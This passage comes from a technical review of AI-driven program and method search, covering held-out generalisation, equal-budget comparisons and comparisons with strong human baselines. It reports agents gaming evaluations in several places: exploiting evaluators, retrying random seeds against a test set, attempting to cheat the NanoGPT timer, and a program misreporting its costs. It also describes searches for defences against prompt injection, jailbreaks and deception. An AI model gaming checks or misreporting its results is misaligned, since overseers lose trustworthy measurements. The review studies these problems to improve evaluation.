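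A count of wins also ignores their size. Based on the eight individual changes, the 95% confidence interval for the Humanoid program's average gain is 0.06 to 0.25. Widening it to allow for the choice among four programs gives 0.02 to 0.29, which still excludes zero. The walker-walk program has the same number of wins, but its interval, −0.04 to 0.23, includes zero because its gains vary more and it lost badly on one task.

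A test on eight tasks can easily miss a useful program. A program that helps on three quarters of all tasks would win on at least seven of eight only 37% of the time. Winning on at least 15 of 20 tasks is about as convincing as winning on seven of eight, and the same program would do that 62% of the time.

The result also depends on the baseline. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues ran two open-source versions of SAC with the same network size and settings as their own version, and these often scored much higher. On HalfCheetah, the Humanoid program raises the score from 0.34 to 0.48, while the open-source version reaches 0.73 without any search. Against the open-source versions, the Humanoid program would win on three of the eight tasks (Hopper, Walker2d and Ant) instead of seven. It might do better if its changes were added to the stronger code. Searches that started from that code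 still improved scores on all nine tasks tested, but the median gain was 2.6%, compared with 39.8% on the 17 tasks where searches started from the weaker code.

### A benchmark built around transfer

MLS-Bench, from May 2026, applies the same idea to research methods in general. Its 140 tasks span 12 areas of machine learning, and in each one an agent has to improve a single component, such as a loss function or an optimizer. Each task has at least three settings, which may differ in dataset, environment or model size.

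Lyu and colleagues restrict what an agent can edit, so that any gain has to come from the method. The editable region is just large enough to contain every established method for the problem. Training length and batch size stay within fixed ranges, and the evaluator rejects models with too many parameters. When they removed the parameter limit on some vision and reinforcement-learning tasks, a few submissions beat the best human method by using a bigger model.

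Every result goes onto a common scale, on which the worst human baseline for a task scores 0 and the best scores 0.5. For a metric with no upper limit, the formula is

score = 2 / (1 + e^(−(x − w)/λ)) − 1, with λ = (r − w) / ln 3

where x is the new result, w the worst baseline and r the best. A method that beats the worst baseline by twice as much as the best one does would score 0.8. The benchmark reports these scores multiplied by 100.

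Each agent had 20 actions, three of which could be tests, and could read the full code of the human methods.

| | First test | Final submission |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 |
| Best human method | | 42.6 |

The human score is below 50 because a method that wins on one metric or setting often loses on another. The agents trailed overall, but Opus 4.6 scored 50.1 on optimization and theory, where the best human methods scored 41.3, and it was also ahead in robotics. All five models are behind those of December 2026, so the table is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

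Lyu and colleagues conclude that agents are better at tuning than at inventing. To test this, they prompted the agents for engineering improvements instead of the usual new method. The weaker models gained from the change, but Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same with either prompt, so the experiment supports the conclusion mainly for weaker models. The experts who read the submissions found a similar pattern in all the models. Most submissions recombined parts of the human methods the agent had been shown. New mechanisms were rare, and the agents usually gave no reason why they should work.

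Iteration produced gains that transferred. The researchers had marked in advance one setting in each task as unlike the others. For most models, the gap between that setting and the rest narrowed from the first submission to the final one.

### Searching on several tasks at once

Longer searches on MLS-Bench went less well. Lyu and colleagues ran OpenEvolve with Gemini 3.1 Pro on a few of the faster tasks and gave it scores from only two of the three settings. Scores in those two settings held steady or rose, while the score in the hidden setting fell. The same happened on two tasks when they used the visible scores to train a Qwen model during the search. A careful agent that runs only three tests may not optimize for the visible settings enough to cause this, but the experiments also differed in other ways.

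Chen and colleagues varied the number of search tasks directly. They measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

share closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

In the main experiment, the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over all the visible benchmarks. One team working on prompt injection saw only one benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two other prompt-injection benchmarks. Three larger teams worked on jailbreaks (requests phrased to get around a model's refusals), each with a different benchmark as its only score. Their best methods improved on those benchmarks, but the average change on measures the teams hadn't seen was within 0.03 of zero.

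With several benchmarks in the score, the methods transferred. For all ten problems, the method at the top of the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, which would happen about once in a thousand tries if the methods were useless. The chosen methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. (They beat ideas from 28 human researchers as well, though the humans could not revise theirs.)

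The audit used Petri, a tool in which one language model generates conversations that tempt another to misbehave. A judge then scores the result from 1 to 10, with higher scores for worse behaviour. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison. The score fell from 8.7 to 2.1 for prompt injection, but only from 7.5 to 5.7 for deception. Anthropic reports that the search closed 85% of the gap on its own deception benchmarks. The audit uses a different scale, but the deception gain looks much less complete in open conversation.

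Much of the improvement on the leaderboard also made no difference in the audit. For deception, a method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, slightly better than the winner. For prompt injection, the middle method scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods per problem, so the gains beyond the middle of the ranking may have been real but too small to detect. They could also have been luck, since each winner was the best of roughly 150 methods.

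The held-out tests should include abilities that the search could have damaged. Here, each method had to avoid a clear drop on three tests of general ability. Scores on the instruction-following test dropped for all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods still passed because the rule allowed for sampling error and could miss a drop of about 11 points.

### Near and far shifts

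The smallest shift between search and test tasks comes from splitting one collection at random. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, Nature, May 2026) describes a Google system that uses Gemini and a tree search to improve scientific code. For one problem, the researchers collected 38 integrals over infinite ranges that `quad()`, the usual Python routine, gets wrong. They used a random 19 for the search and kept the other 19 for testing. After 1,000 candidates, the best program cut the infinite range into finite pieces, integrated each piece and used a classical technique to estimate the sum of the resulting series.

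The program got 17 of the 19 unseen integrals right to within 3%. With so few integrals, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 99%. All 38 integrals oscillate and were chosen because `quad()` fails on them, so the result doesn't show how the program handles other kinds of difficult integral. It should be safe on easy ones, because it calls `quad()` first and switches methods only when the output indicates a problem.

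The same system passed a harder test with single-cell data, where programs must remove differences between laboratories while keeping the biological ones. Aygün and colleagues used 20,000 cells from one dataset for the search and another 20,000 to choose among three repeated searches, then tested the chosen programs on six other datasets. *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI-powered empirical software* (Dorfman and Brenner, 2025) reports that 40 of the system's methods beat the best published one, the top method by 14%. The 14% is probably a little high because it is the best of many scores on the same six datasets. The researchers had also picked a search dataset that resembled those six, so the test data differed less from the search data than they could have.

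A forecasting model has to keep working in later periods. According to Dorfman and Brenner, the system's main model for predicting American COVID-19 hospital admissions beat the official forecast, which combines the predictions of many expert teams, over the 2024–25 season. But on three held-out weeks in April 2025, its error was 14.39, 12% higher than the official forecast's 12.85. Another program from the system, which combined two teams' methods, had an error of 11.63. It had come second in the weeks used for validation, so it wasn't singled out only because it did well on the test weeks. Because the three test weeks were consecutive and came from one epidemic, they are closer to one independent test than to three.

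A program found by search can do well on larger problems but poorly on problems of a different kind. In online bin packing, items are placed one at a time into bins of fixed capacity, using as few bins as possible. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used FunSearch to evolve a heuristic on instances of 120 items, then tested it on instances of up to 1,000 items from the same family. At 120 items, it used 5.3% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 5.8% for best fit, a standard rule that puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it. At 1,000 items, the figures were 2.5% and 4.9%, so its lead grew. *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) tested heuristics evolved with language models on a much broader range of instances. Most generalised poorly, while simple older rules held up better. A heuristic can exploit the typical item sizes in one family of instances, an advantage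 that remains when the number of items changes but is lost when their sizes change.

A similar limit appears in measures of a language model's uncertainty, which people use to detect false statements. *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (Seleznyov, Korbut et al., 2026) used gpt-oss-120b and several Claude models to evolve such measures. The search scored them on short factual claims from one dataset. Across the test sets of that dataset and eight others, the best measures beat the strongest human-designed one on six and tied on one, with an average improvement of up to 6.7%.

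Each of the six wins is statistically significant on its own dataset, but that doesn't establish that the measures would win on most new datasets. If the other two datasets count as losses, the record is six wins out of eight, and eight flips of a fair coin give six or more heads about 14% of the time.

The measures stopped helping when the task changed. Seleznyov and colleagues used them to decide which longer answers, such as summaries and translations, a model should withhold. The top Claude-written measure scored 54.3, compared with 54.4 for the simple measure the search had started from, and several others did worse. New searches on the new task produced measures about as good as the existing ones.

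*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues (April 2026), tested its methods under several shifts. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The score is the share of the gap the strong model closes between its weak teacher's performance (0) and its own performance when trained on correct labels (1). On chat data the agents reached 0.97, while two of the researchers had reached 0.23 by tuning published methods for a week. The 0.97 is a search score, because the agents could submit to the test set as often as they liked, and some kept trying random seeds until one scored well.

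In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Wen and colleagues then applied two of the ideas to mathematics and code, retuning the settings but not changing the methods. The best idea recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The other recovered 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. They explain that this idea relies on the strong model's guesses before training, which are much less accurate for code.

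Testing on harder data of the same type would not have caught every problem. One agent working on mathematics noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, and another, working on code, learned to recognise which model had written a solution. Ideas that exploited patterns like these also did well on the harder mathematics and code problems set aside to test generalisation. The patterns came from how the researchers had built the whole collection, so only testing on data from elsewhere could reveal them.

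### Deployment as the last held-out test

Putting a program into use tests it under conditions that nobody chose for the test. In the best-known example, AlphaEvolve used a simulator supplied with past workloads to evolve a short formula that helps decide which machine in Google's data centres should run each job. Novikov and colleagues checked the formula on newer workloads, and Google then deployed it. Measurements across the company's machines agreed with the simulator. On average, the formula recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, which would otherwise sit idle because machines had run out of either memory or processor time.

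Wen and colleagues had less success when they tried one of their ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The best version scored 0.5 points higher than the baseline, which is within the noise. They suspect the signal they extracted from the model's own preferences was too weak, and they tried only one simple way of extracting it.

It isn't entirely clear which idea failed. Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective method, but the research write-up identifies it as one that recovered 0.78 of the gap in the search, not the one that recovered 0.97. If the write-up is right, the idea that transferred best to mathematics and code has not been tested in production.

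Running the search on the production model itself avoids the need to transfer improvements to a new model. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version reached 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Because the audit score guided the search, the result still needs a separate test that the search did not use.

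Published deployments are a biased sample. Companies deploy programs that have already passed several tests, and they have more reason to announce a saving than a change that did nothing, so it is unusual that the failed trial on Sonnet 4 was made public. Counting deployed programs would overstate how often programs found by search still help in real use. Estimating that rate would require a company to publish the outcome of every program it tried to deploy.

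### Gains before and after the shift

The rows below use different units, so the comparison that matters is between the last two columns of each row.

| Study | Kind of shift | Gain on the search task | Gain after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EliteTable*, Acrobot | New episodes of the same task | Search score rose | Median change of −6.4 points |
| Aygün and colleagues, integrals | Random half of the same collection | Not reported as a count | 17 of 19 correct to within 3% |
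| Aygün and colleagues, main COVID-19 model | Three later weeks | Beat the official forecast over the season | Error 12% higher than the official forecast |
| Romera-Paredes and colleagues, bin packing | From 120 items to 1,000 | 0.5 points better than best fit | 2.5 points better than best fit |
| Li and colleagues, Humanoid program | Eight other movement tasks | +0.056 | +0.157 on average |
| Li and colleagues, Walker2d program | Eight other movement tasks | +0.113 | −0.134 on average |
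| Lyu and colleagues, OpenEvolve | One hidden setting of three | Held steady or rose | Fell |
| Chen and colleagues, prompt injection with one search benchmark | Two other benchmarks | 70.9% of the gap closed | −11.9% and 2.0% |
| Chen and colleagues, deception with several search benchmarks | Open-ended audit | 85% of the gap closed | Bad-behaviour score fell from 7.5 to 5.7 |
| Seleznyov and colleagues, top Claude-written measure | From short claims to longer answers | Beat the human-designed measures | 0.1 points worse than the starting measure |
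| Wen and colleagues, best idea | From chat to mathematics and code | 0.97 of the gap recovered | 0.94 and 0.47 |
| Wen and colleagues, idea tried in production | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.78 of the gap recovered | +0.5 points, within the noise |
| Novikov and colleagues, job scheduling | From a simulator to Google's data centres | Beat the existing rule | 0.7% of computing capacity recovered |

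## Comparing search methods at equal cost

Even when a program passes every held-out test, the search method may not be the reason, because almost any method will find good programs if it tries enough of them. Suppose that one in a thousand programs a model writes from scratch beats the current record. The chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts will beat it is then about 10%, and with 2,000 attempts it is about 86%. If a team sets a record after 2,000 attempts with an elaborate evolutionary system, it has learned little about whether the evolutionary search helped until it tries a simpler method with the same budget.

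In the late 2010s, research on neural architecture search, which automates the design of neural networks, compared new methods with weak versions of random search. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, found that earlier papers had tried only a handful of random networks or had trained every one in full. They added early stopping, which drops weak networks partway through training, and gave random search about as much compute as DARTS, a leading method. Random search reached an error of 2.85% on an image benchmark, where ENAS, another leading method, had reported 2.89%. On a language benchmark, it reached a perplexity of 56.4, against 56.3 for ENAS. DARTS was still better, but by much less than published comparisons had suggested. A second version of random search, in which all the networks shared one set of weights, set a record on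 the language benchmark and roughly matched DARTS on images.

### Two baselines without selection

Gideoni and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for program search in February 2026. Their two baselines were best-of-N sampling and sequential conditioned sampling. In sequential conditioned sampling, the model writes 20 programs per round. From the second round on, the prompt includes three programs picked at random from those that ran successfully in the previous round. After ten rounds, the process restarts from scratch. Both baselines use scores only to choose the final program.

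| Domain | Budget per problem | Rival | Best-of-N sampling | Conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical bounds | $20 in model fees | ShinkaEvolve | Won 2, tied 2, lost 5 | Won 4, tied 2, lost 3 |
| Ten Kaggle competitions | 24 hours on one GPU | AIDE | Won 2, lost 8 | Won 6, lost 4 |
| Ten heuristic optimization contests | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | Won 8 | Won 8 |

On the nine mathematical problems, every method used Gemini 2.5 models and a prompt with little expert knowledge. Conditioned sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems. Against ShinkaEvolve, best-of-N sampling won on two, tied on two and lost on five. Both wins were on problems where all three methods fell short of results people had already found. One was the kissing number in 11 dimensions, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one. Best-of-N sampling found 438 and ShinkaEvolve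 402, but the record before AlphaEvolve was 592.

Conditioned sampling's four wins and three losses against ShinkaEvolve also don't show which method is better, especially since the researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. Still, ShinkaEvolve showed no clear advantage despite having tens of settings and taking about ten hours per problem, compared with one to three for the baselines.

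The baselines' advantage was clearer in the heuristic contests. If two methods were equally good, a given one would win at least eight of ten contests only about 5% of the time. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that ShinkaEvolve loses time by editing parts of files instead of rewriting them, or that its sequential search follows poor early choices. Either problem might matter less in a run longer than 50 programs. They also compared the winning programs on the contests' public tests, so the ranking could differ on the private tests.

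On Kaggle, best-of-N sampling did much worse than AIDE. Programs for these competitions almost never ran on the first attempt, so the researchers had to give both baselines a step in which the model debugs its own code. Even with this step, best-of-N sampling, which starts from scratch each time, did much worse than conditioned sampling, which builds on working code.

### Hints and problem formulations

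A comparison at equal budgets can still be unfair if one method's prompt contains more expert advice. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing suggests, for example, varying the sizes of the circles and using particular numerical optimizers. ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt containing minimal expert knowledge. With so few runs, a split this favorable to the default prompt would occur by chance about one time in five even if the prompts made no difference.

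The same advice made the baselines worse, lowering the sum of radii from 2.632 to 2.626 for best-of-N sampling and from 2.636 to 2.621 for conditioned sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the advice to correct mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tended to make. If so, giving every method the same prompt isn't enough for a fair test when that prompt was tuned for one of them. Best-of-N sampling did match ShinkaEvolve's packing with 1,000 samples when it was given a routine that computes the best radii exactly for any set of centres.

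Changing the problem itself had a larger effect. In one of the nine problems, the uncertainty inequality, a program looks for a function that minimizes a certain constant. The best value before AlphaEvolve was 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rescaled the polynomials that make up the function, which avoided some numerical problems, and allowed eight terms instead of four. With this change, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget. The reformulation, which people designed, lowered the constant by roughly twenty times as much as the earlier searches had.

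If a paper introduces a new search method and a new formulation of the problem together, its record result could come entirely from the formulation. This matters for claims about discovery as well as for comparisons between search methods.

### Where evolution clearly won

The best evidence for evolution comes from AIRA2, the Kaggle agent that Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran on Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. They compared the full system with a version that had no evolution, in which eight agents each had a GPU and wrote one solution after another from scratch, with no memory of their earlier ones. When time ran out, the researchers picked the solution that scored best on the selection set, as they did for the full system.

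| Percentile rank after | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Independent best-of-K | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Difference | 5.2 | 7.8 | 10.8 |

Each percentile rank has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The difference at three hours could easily be noise, but the difference at 72 hours is more than twice its standard error, even if we treat the two sets of results as independent. The actual uncertainty is probably smaller, because both versions attempted the same competitions. In the 48 hours after the first day, independent sampling gained only 1.2 points, while evolution gained 4.2.

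On Kaggle, these results mostly agree with those of Gideoni and colleagues, despite the apparent contradiction. In both studies, agents that started from scratch each time did worse than agents that built on earlier solutions. The simple baseline that did well on Kaggle was conditioned sampling, and the AIRA2 experiment didn't include an equivalent. The experiment therefore shows that building on earlier solutions is valuable, but not that it is necessary to rank parent solutions by score or combine pairs of them.

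Run length explains some of the remaining difference. AIRA2 used up to 576 GPU-hours per run on modern H200 processors, and evolution's lead grew with time. Gideoni and colleagues used 24 hours on one older processor. Tools are a less likely explanation. AIRA2's agents could run commands, read error messages and fix their code before submitting, but this should also have helped independent attempts, since each one could recover from its own bugs.

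The domain probably matters most. A good program for a mathematical bound is often a numerical optimizer that itself searches for several minutes, so the model can write a strong one in a single attempt. A winning Kaggle entry combines many separate decisions about data, models and training, and testing each one can take hours. In one competition on molecular properties, AIRA2 added a training target and its score dropped. The logs showed that training had used only 15 minutes of a possible nine hours, so AIRA2 trained a larger model for longer and won a medal. Making that correction required memory of the failed attempt.

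Like evolution, the choice of model and the evaluation method had large effects on AIRA2's score. Replacing Gemini 3.0 with Gemini 3.1 raised the 72-hour rank from 76.0 to 83.1, and the hidden, consistent evaluation added more points than evolution did.

### Building on the best program so far

Hill Sampling, the wide version of the (1+1) loop, lies between independent sampling and full evolution. In September 2026, Beck and colleagues compared it with repeated edits of the original program, using three runs per method and the same number of model responses. Hill Sampling did better on circle packing and on Erdős' minimum-overlap problem, which asks how small the overlap between a function and its complement can be. The methods didn't differ significantly on a third problem, about sums and differences of sets of integers. Its starting program considered only integers below 250, while the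 best known sets extend into the millions, so the formulation may again have limited every method.

Its best circle packing took 4 hours and 33 minutes on eight H100 processors, with the small open model gpt-oss-20b, and beat the previous published record by less than a hundred-millionth. On the Erdős problem, a 12-hour run beat AlphaEvolve's result but not that of TTT-Discover, which retrains a larger model during the search. On the same problem, Beck and colleagues also tried adding archives, diversity rules, subpopulations and feedback from running the code, but none gave a significant improvement.

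Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested such additions on a much larger scale in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*. Their baseline also edits the best program so far several times per round. They added parts of OpenEvolve and TTT-Discover to it one by one, giving 30 search methods in all. They ran these on three mathematical problems with four open models of 3 to 120 billion parameters. For each combination of model and problem, every method could generate the same number of programs.

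Each method's score is the estimated probability that its best of five runs beats the best of five baseline runs on at least seven of the 12 pairings. The top method edits the best program 80% of the time and a random earlier one otherwise. It scored 0.91, which would be significant if it were the only method tested (p = 0.023), but p rises to 0.68 after correcting for the number of methods. The full OpenEvolve recipe came last, at 0.03. With only five runs per pairing, the experiment could have missed a modest real advantage, so it doesn't prove that the methods are equally good. But the results make it hard to argue that OpenEvolve's extra machinery is worth using by default, at least with open models of this size.

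### How many runs, and how long

A budget of 8,000 programs allows one search of 8,000 iterations or forty searches of 200. Most papers run one to three searches of a fixed length and rank the methods by the results. *Evolution or Illusion?*, the IBM study from September 2026, tested how much the ranking depends on the number and length of searches. It ran OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve with GPT-5 mini on five tasks, using forty searches of 200 iterations for each method on each task.

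From these logs, the researchers could calculate the result of any smaller budget without new runs. To find the expected score from *k* searches, they averaged the best score over every possible choice of *k* from the forty. If the *n* observed scores in increasing order are x₁ to xₙ, then

expected best of k = Σ xⱼ × C(j − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k)

where the sum runs from j = k to n and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that xⱼ is the highest score in a random group of k.

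Suppose method A scored 5, 6, 6 and 7 in four searches and method B scored 2, 4, 6 and 10. A single search gives 6 on average with A and 5.5 with B. There are six ways to choose two of the four searches. For B, the best score is 10 in three of these pairs, 6 in two and 4 in one, so the expected best is (30 + 12 + 4)/6 ≈ 7.7. For A, it is 6.5. Method A is therefore the better choice if you can run only one search, but B is better if you can run two.

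The same calculation works for shorter searches. If B's four searches had reached 2, 4, 5 and 8 halfway through, the best of two half-length searches would average 6.3. That is higher than the 5.5 from one full search, which uses the same total number of programs.

The ranking of the real methods changed with the number of searches. On the Heilbronn problem, where points must be placed in a triangle so that no three form a very small triangle, AdaEvolve ranked first with one search (0.0304 against 0.0296 for EvoX), but EvoX ranked first with forty (0.0352 against 0.0350). On Cloudcast, which plans data transfers between cloud regions, EvoX moved from last to first. The ranking also changed on transaction scheduling, but the skipped transactions distort those scores.

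The rankings at forty searches are less reliable than they look. With all forty included, the expected best is the highest score observed, so each method's rank depends on one program. The Cloudcast reversal may have depended on a faulty program. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (October 2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues audited programs from what appear to be the same runs. They found that EvoX's best Cloudcast program had misreported the price of its transfers. Without that program, EvoX no longer led AdaEvolve at the budget they examined.

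The best split between the number of searches and their length also varied. With a total of about 800 programs on PRISM, a task in scheduling language-model requests, EvoX did best with four searches of 196 iterations and OpenEvolve with 36 searches of 22 iterations. But EvoX scored 26.254 with one full search and 26.256 with forty shorter ones, so the split hardly matters for EvoX on that task.

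Researchers facing a new problem don't know the best method or split in advance. Gupta and colleagues propose starting many searches and dropping the weak ones. Their best schedule runs 12 searches for a quarter of their length, continues five to the halfway point and two to the three-quarter mark, and finishes one. This uses the same budget as five full searches, since (12 + 5 + 2 + 1)/4 = 5. In a simulation based on their logged runs, the schedule averaged 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for five full searches with the baseline. Almost nine tenths of that gain came from the Heilbronn problem.

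### Tokens instead of candidates

The grid study gave each method the same number of programs, but some methods use more tokens per program than others. An evolutionary prompt contains the program to be edited and some earlier ones, and it gets longer as the search goes on. Best-of-N sampling needs only the task description. In the IBM logs, Oved and colleagues found that one evolutionary candidate used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, depending on the method and task, while one independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. A 200-iteration OpenEvolve search, at an average of 23,000 tokens per candidate, uses 4.6 million. That is enough for about 900 independent samples, but a comparison that gives each method the same number of candidates would allow only 200.

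Oved and colleagues then removed programs that had exploited the evaluators and repeated the comparison with the same number of tokens for each method. Evolution's advantage over best-of-N sampling was 5% or less for 12 of the 15 combinations of method and task. The other three were all on Heilbronn, where its advantage was 23% to 28%.

Comparing the methods at equal tokens instead of equal candidates reduced the evolutionary systems' average advantage over sampling only from 9% to 7%, because sampling had nearly stopped improving and gained little from its extra attempts. Removing the exploit on transaction scheduling changed AdaEvolve's result far more, from five times the sampling score to 1.02 times. The budget correction is therefore smaller than the paper suggests when it concludes that the margin used to justify evolutionary systems often comes from how the budget is counted.

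An important difference can also look trivial as a percentage. EvoX's 4% lead on circle packing is roughly the difference between scores of 2.53 and 2.636. AlphaEvolve's celebrated improvement on the same problem, from 2.634 to 2.636, was less than 0.1%, so sampling that stalls at 2.53 falls far short of setting a record.

The comparison probably understates evolution's advantage too, because it stopped when the 8,000 independent samples per task ran out. That was after about a fifth of the evolutionary data, and evolution was still improving. The results also depend on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the results on the two mathematical tasks were similar, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution beat sampling by an average of 30% on the three systems tasks. On Cloudcast, its lead grew from about 5% or less to more than 50%.

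### What each unit leaves out

| Unit | What it leaves out | What it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Prompt length, retries and the time to run each program | Methods with long prompts |
| Model calls | The size of each call | Methods that request several programs at once |
| Tokens | Differences in price between kinds of token | Methods with short prompts |
| Model fees in dollars | The cost of running the programs | Methods that use cheaper models |
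| GPU-hours | Model fees, unless the model runs on the same GPUs | Methods that learn a lot from each experiment |
| Wall-clock time | The number of machines | Methods that run in parallel |

Counting model calls is an unreliable way to compare search methods, because one call can return several programs. TurboEvolve, a system by Yang and colleagues, asks the model for up to seven different programs in one response. If the prompt is 20,000 tokens and each program is 2,000, five separate calls use 110,000 tokens, while one call for five programs uses 30,000. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by setting their budget in model fees, which account for retries and discounts for repeated prompts.

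Comparing methods by fees is also fairer to evolutionary search than comparing them by token count. Most of the extra tokens in an evolutionary search are probably in the prompts, and providers usually charge less for prompt tokens than for output tokens. An evolutionary candidate that uses as many tokens as six samples may therefore cost less than those samples.

Using equal tokens doesn't make a comparison fair if the two methods have different time limits for each program. Beck and colleagues got much better results in some cases by letting each program run for 20 seconds instead of 5, with no change in the number of model responses.

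Which search method ranks higher can depend on whether they are compared at the same number of candidates, calls or tokens. On Cloudcast, OpenEvolve beat best-of-N sampling by 2% with the same number of candidates and by 1% with the same number of calls, but lost by 1% with the same number of tokens. The uncertainty range for the token comparison runs from a 3% loss to a 12% win, so we can't tell from it which method is better.

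AIRA2 provides an example with larger differences. Besides the two eight-GPU versions, Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran evolution on a single GPU.

| Equal budget | Independent sampling on eight GPUs | Evolution on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours of wall-clock time | 64.0 | 56.8 |
| 24 GPU-hours | 54.7 (after 3 hours) | 56.8 (after 24 hours) |

Independent sampling scores 7 points higher than evolution when time is short and idle machines are available. When compute is billed by the GPU-hour, evolution scores 2 points higher, but that difference is within the noise.

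Independent sampling on eight GPUs levelled off after about nine hours, or 72 GPU-hours, at the rank that one GPU with evolution reached after 72 hours. The two methods had therefore used about the same amount of compute, and the eight GPUs got there in an eighth of the time. Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that independent sampling in effect wastes seven of its eight GPUs, but the waste began only when the GPUs kept running after results had levelled off.

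## Comparing with strong human work

A search method can beat every other method on the same budget and still do worse than an expert. Claims that AI speeds up research depend on the comparison with that expert. If an expert could have improved the code in an afternoon, the search has saved an afternoon of work but hasn't advanced the field.

### What makes a baseline strong

AlgoTune, a 2025 benchmark in which language models speed up numerical programs, contains a clear example of a weak baseline. One of its largest gains, a 142-fold speedup on a network problem, came from replacing plain Python with calls to BLAS, a standard library of fast linear-algebra routines. Most people who write numerical software would have done the same.

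A speedup like this is the product of two factors:

measured speedup = (competent human version vs baseline) × (AI version vs competent human version)

The model's contribution can differ for the same 142-fold speedup. If a competent programmer would have made the program 142 times as fast with the same library, the second factor is 1 and the model has added nothing new. If the programmer would have made it only 100 times as fast, the second factor is 1.42.

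Isolating the second factor requires a baseline that is strong in four respects. First, it has to be current, because human records also improve. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly, has an optimizer track in which contestants try to reach a target loss in the fewest steps. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that in May an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 set a record of 2,930 steps, against a human best of 2,990. By August the human record had fallen to 2,600.

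The baseline also has to run in the same codebase and on the same machine as the new version. In one submission to the main speedrun, the published record was 86.10 seconds, but the same code took 86.74 seconds on the contributor's machine. The improved version took 86.22 seconds there, which is slower than the published record but 0.52 seconds faster than the rerun. The maintainer credits the 0.52-second improvement, even though it is smaller than the 0.64-second difference between the machines.

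The third requirement is comparable tuning, which AdamW did not get in several of the papers that reported beating it. MLS-Bench checks both the code and the tuning of its human methods before adding a task.

Finally, a fair comparison requires that people and agents have comparable time and compute. An agent that runs 150 experiments has a large advantage over a person who can run none, even if the person has better ideas.

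### METR's runs on the NanoGPT speedrun

In July 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared agents with a very strong baseline. In the main speedrun, contestants race to bring a model's validation loss down to 3.28 on eight H100 processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 38 contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 90 seconds.

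METR started its agents from record 78, set in March 2026 at 85.56 seconds. It ran six models once each, for up to five days and $10,000, counting both model fees and GPU time. Each agent could use 32 H100s at once. METR kept the timer and the loss calculation in files that the agents couldn't edit, because agents had tried to cheat in earlier versions of the task.

The agents were told to confirm promising programs with eight runs, but progress was still overstated in their logs, as the winner's curse predicts. METR therefore reran every program reported as an improvement, plus the three best from each $500 of spending, at least 40 times. All the apparent progress by GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, two models from 2025, was noise. Opus 4.8's final program was about 1.5% (1.3 seconds) faster than the starting code, and GPT-5.5's was about 1% faster.

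METR then asked the speedrun's maintainer to review the ten main changes these two models had made. The maintainer would merge seven of them, but considered only three to be good optimizations and the other four less general. GPT-5.5 timed the training steps and then rewrote the data-loading code, a change the maintainer called the "coolest one". Opus 4.8 cut the schedule from 1,450 steps to 1,390 and gave a larger share of them to the final stage, which trains on longer text.

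One of the three rejected changes made no difference to the speed. The other two were tuned to the exact target loss. Opus 4.8's change kept training past the end of the schedule until the loss reached 3.28, and GPT-5.5's change stopped updating part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target. The maintainer thought freezing parts of a network late in training was a reasonable technique, but that this version was too brittle to merge.

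The mergeable changes account for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, or roughly 0.9% and 0.5% of the training time. These shares are approximate because they rely on scores recorded during the runs. By those scores, Opus 4.8's five changes add up to about 2% and GPT-5.5's to about 1.65%. Both totals are larger than the gains METR measured when it reran the final programs.

METR ran each model only once, so it can't say how much results vary between runs of the same model. The two gains are better supported than the ranking of Opus 4.8 above GPT-5.5.

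### What people pay for a 1% speedup

A gain of 1.5% is about the size of the gains that human contributors to the speedrun now make. Since record 19, set in early 2025, people have cut the training time by 57%, or about 1.3% per record.

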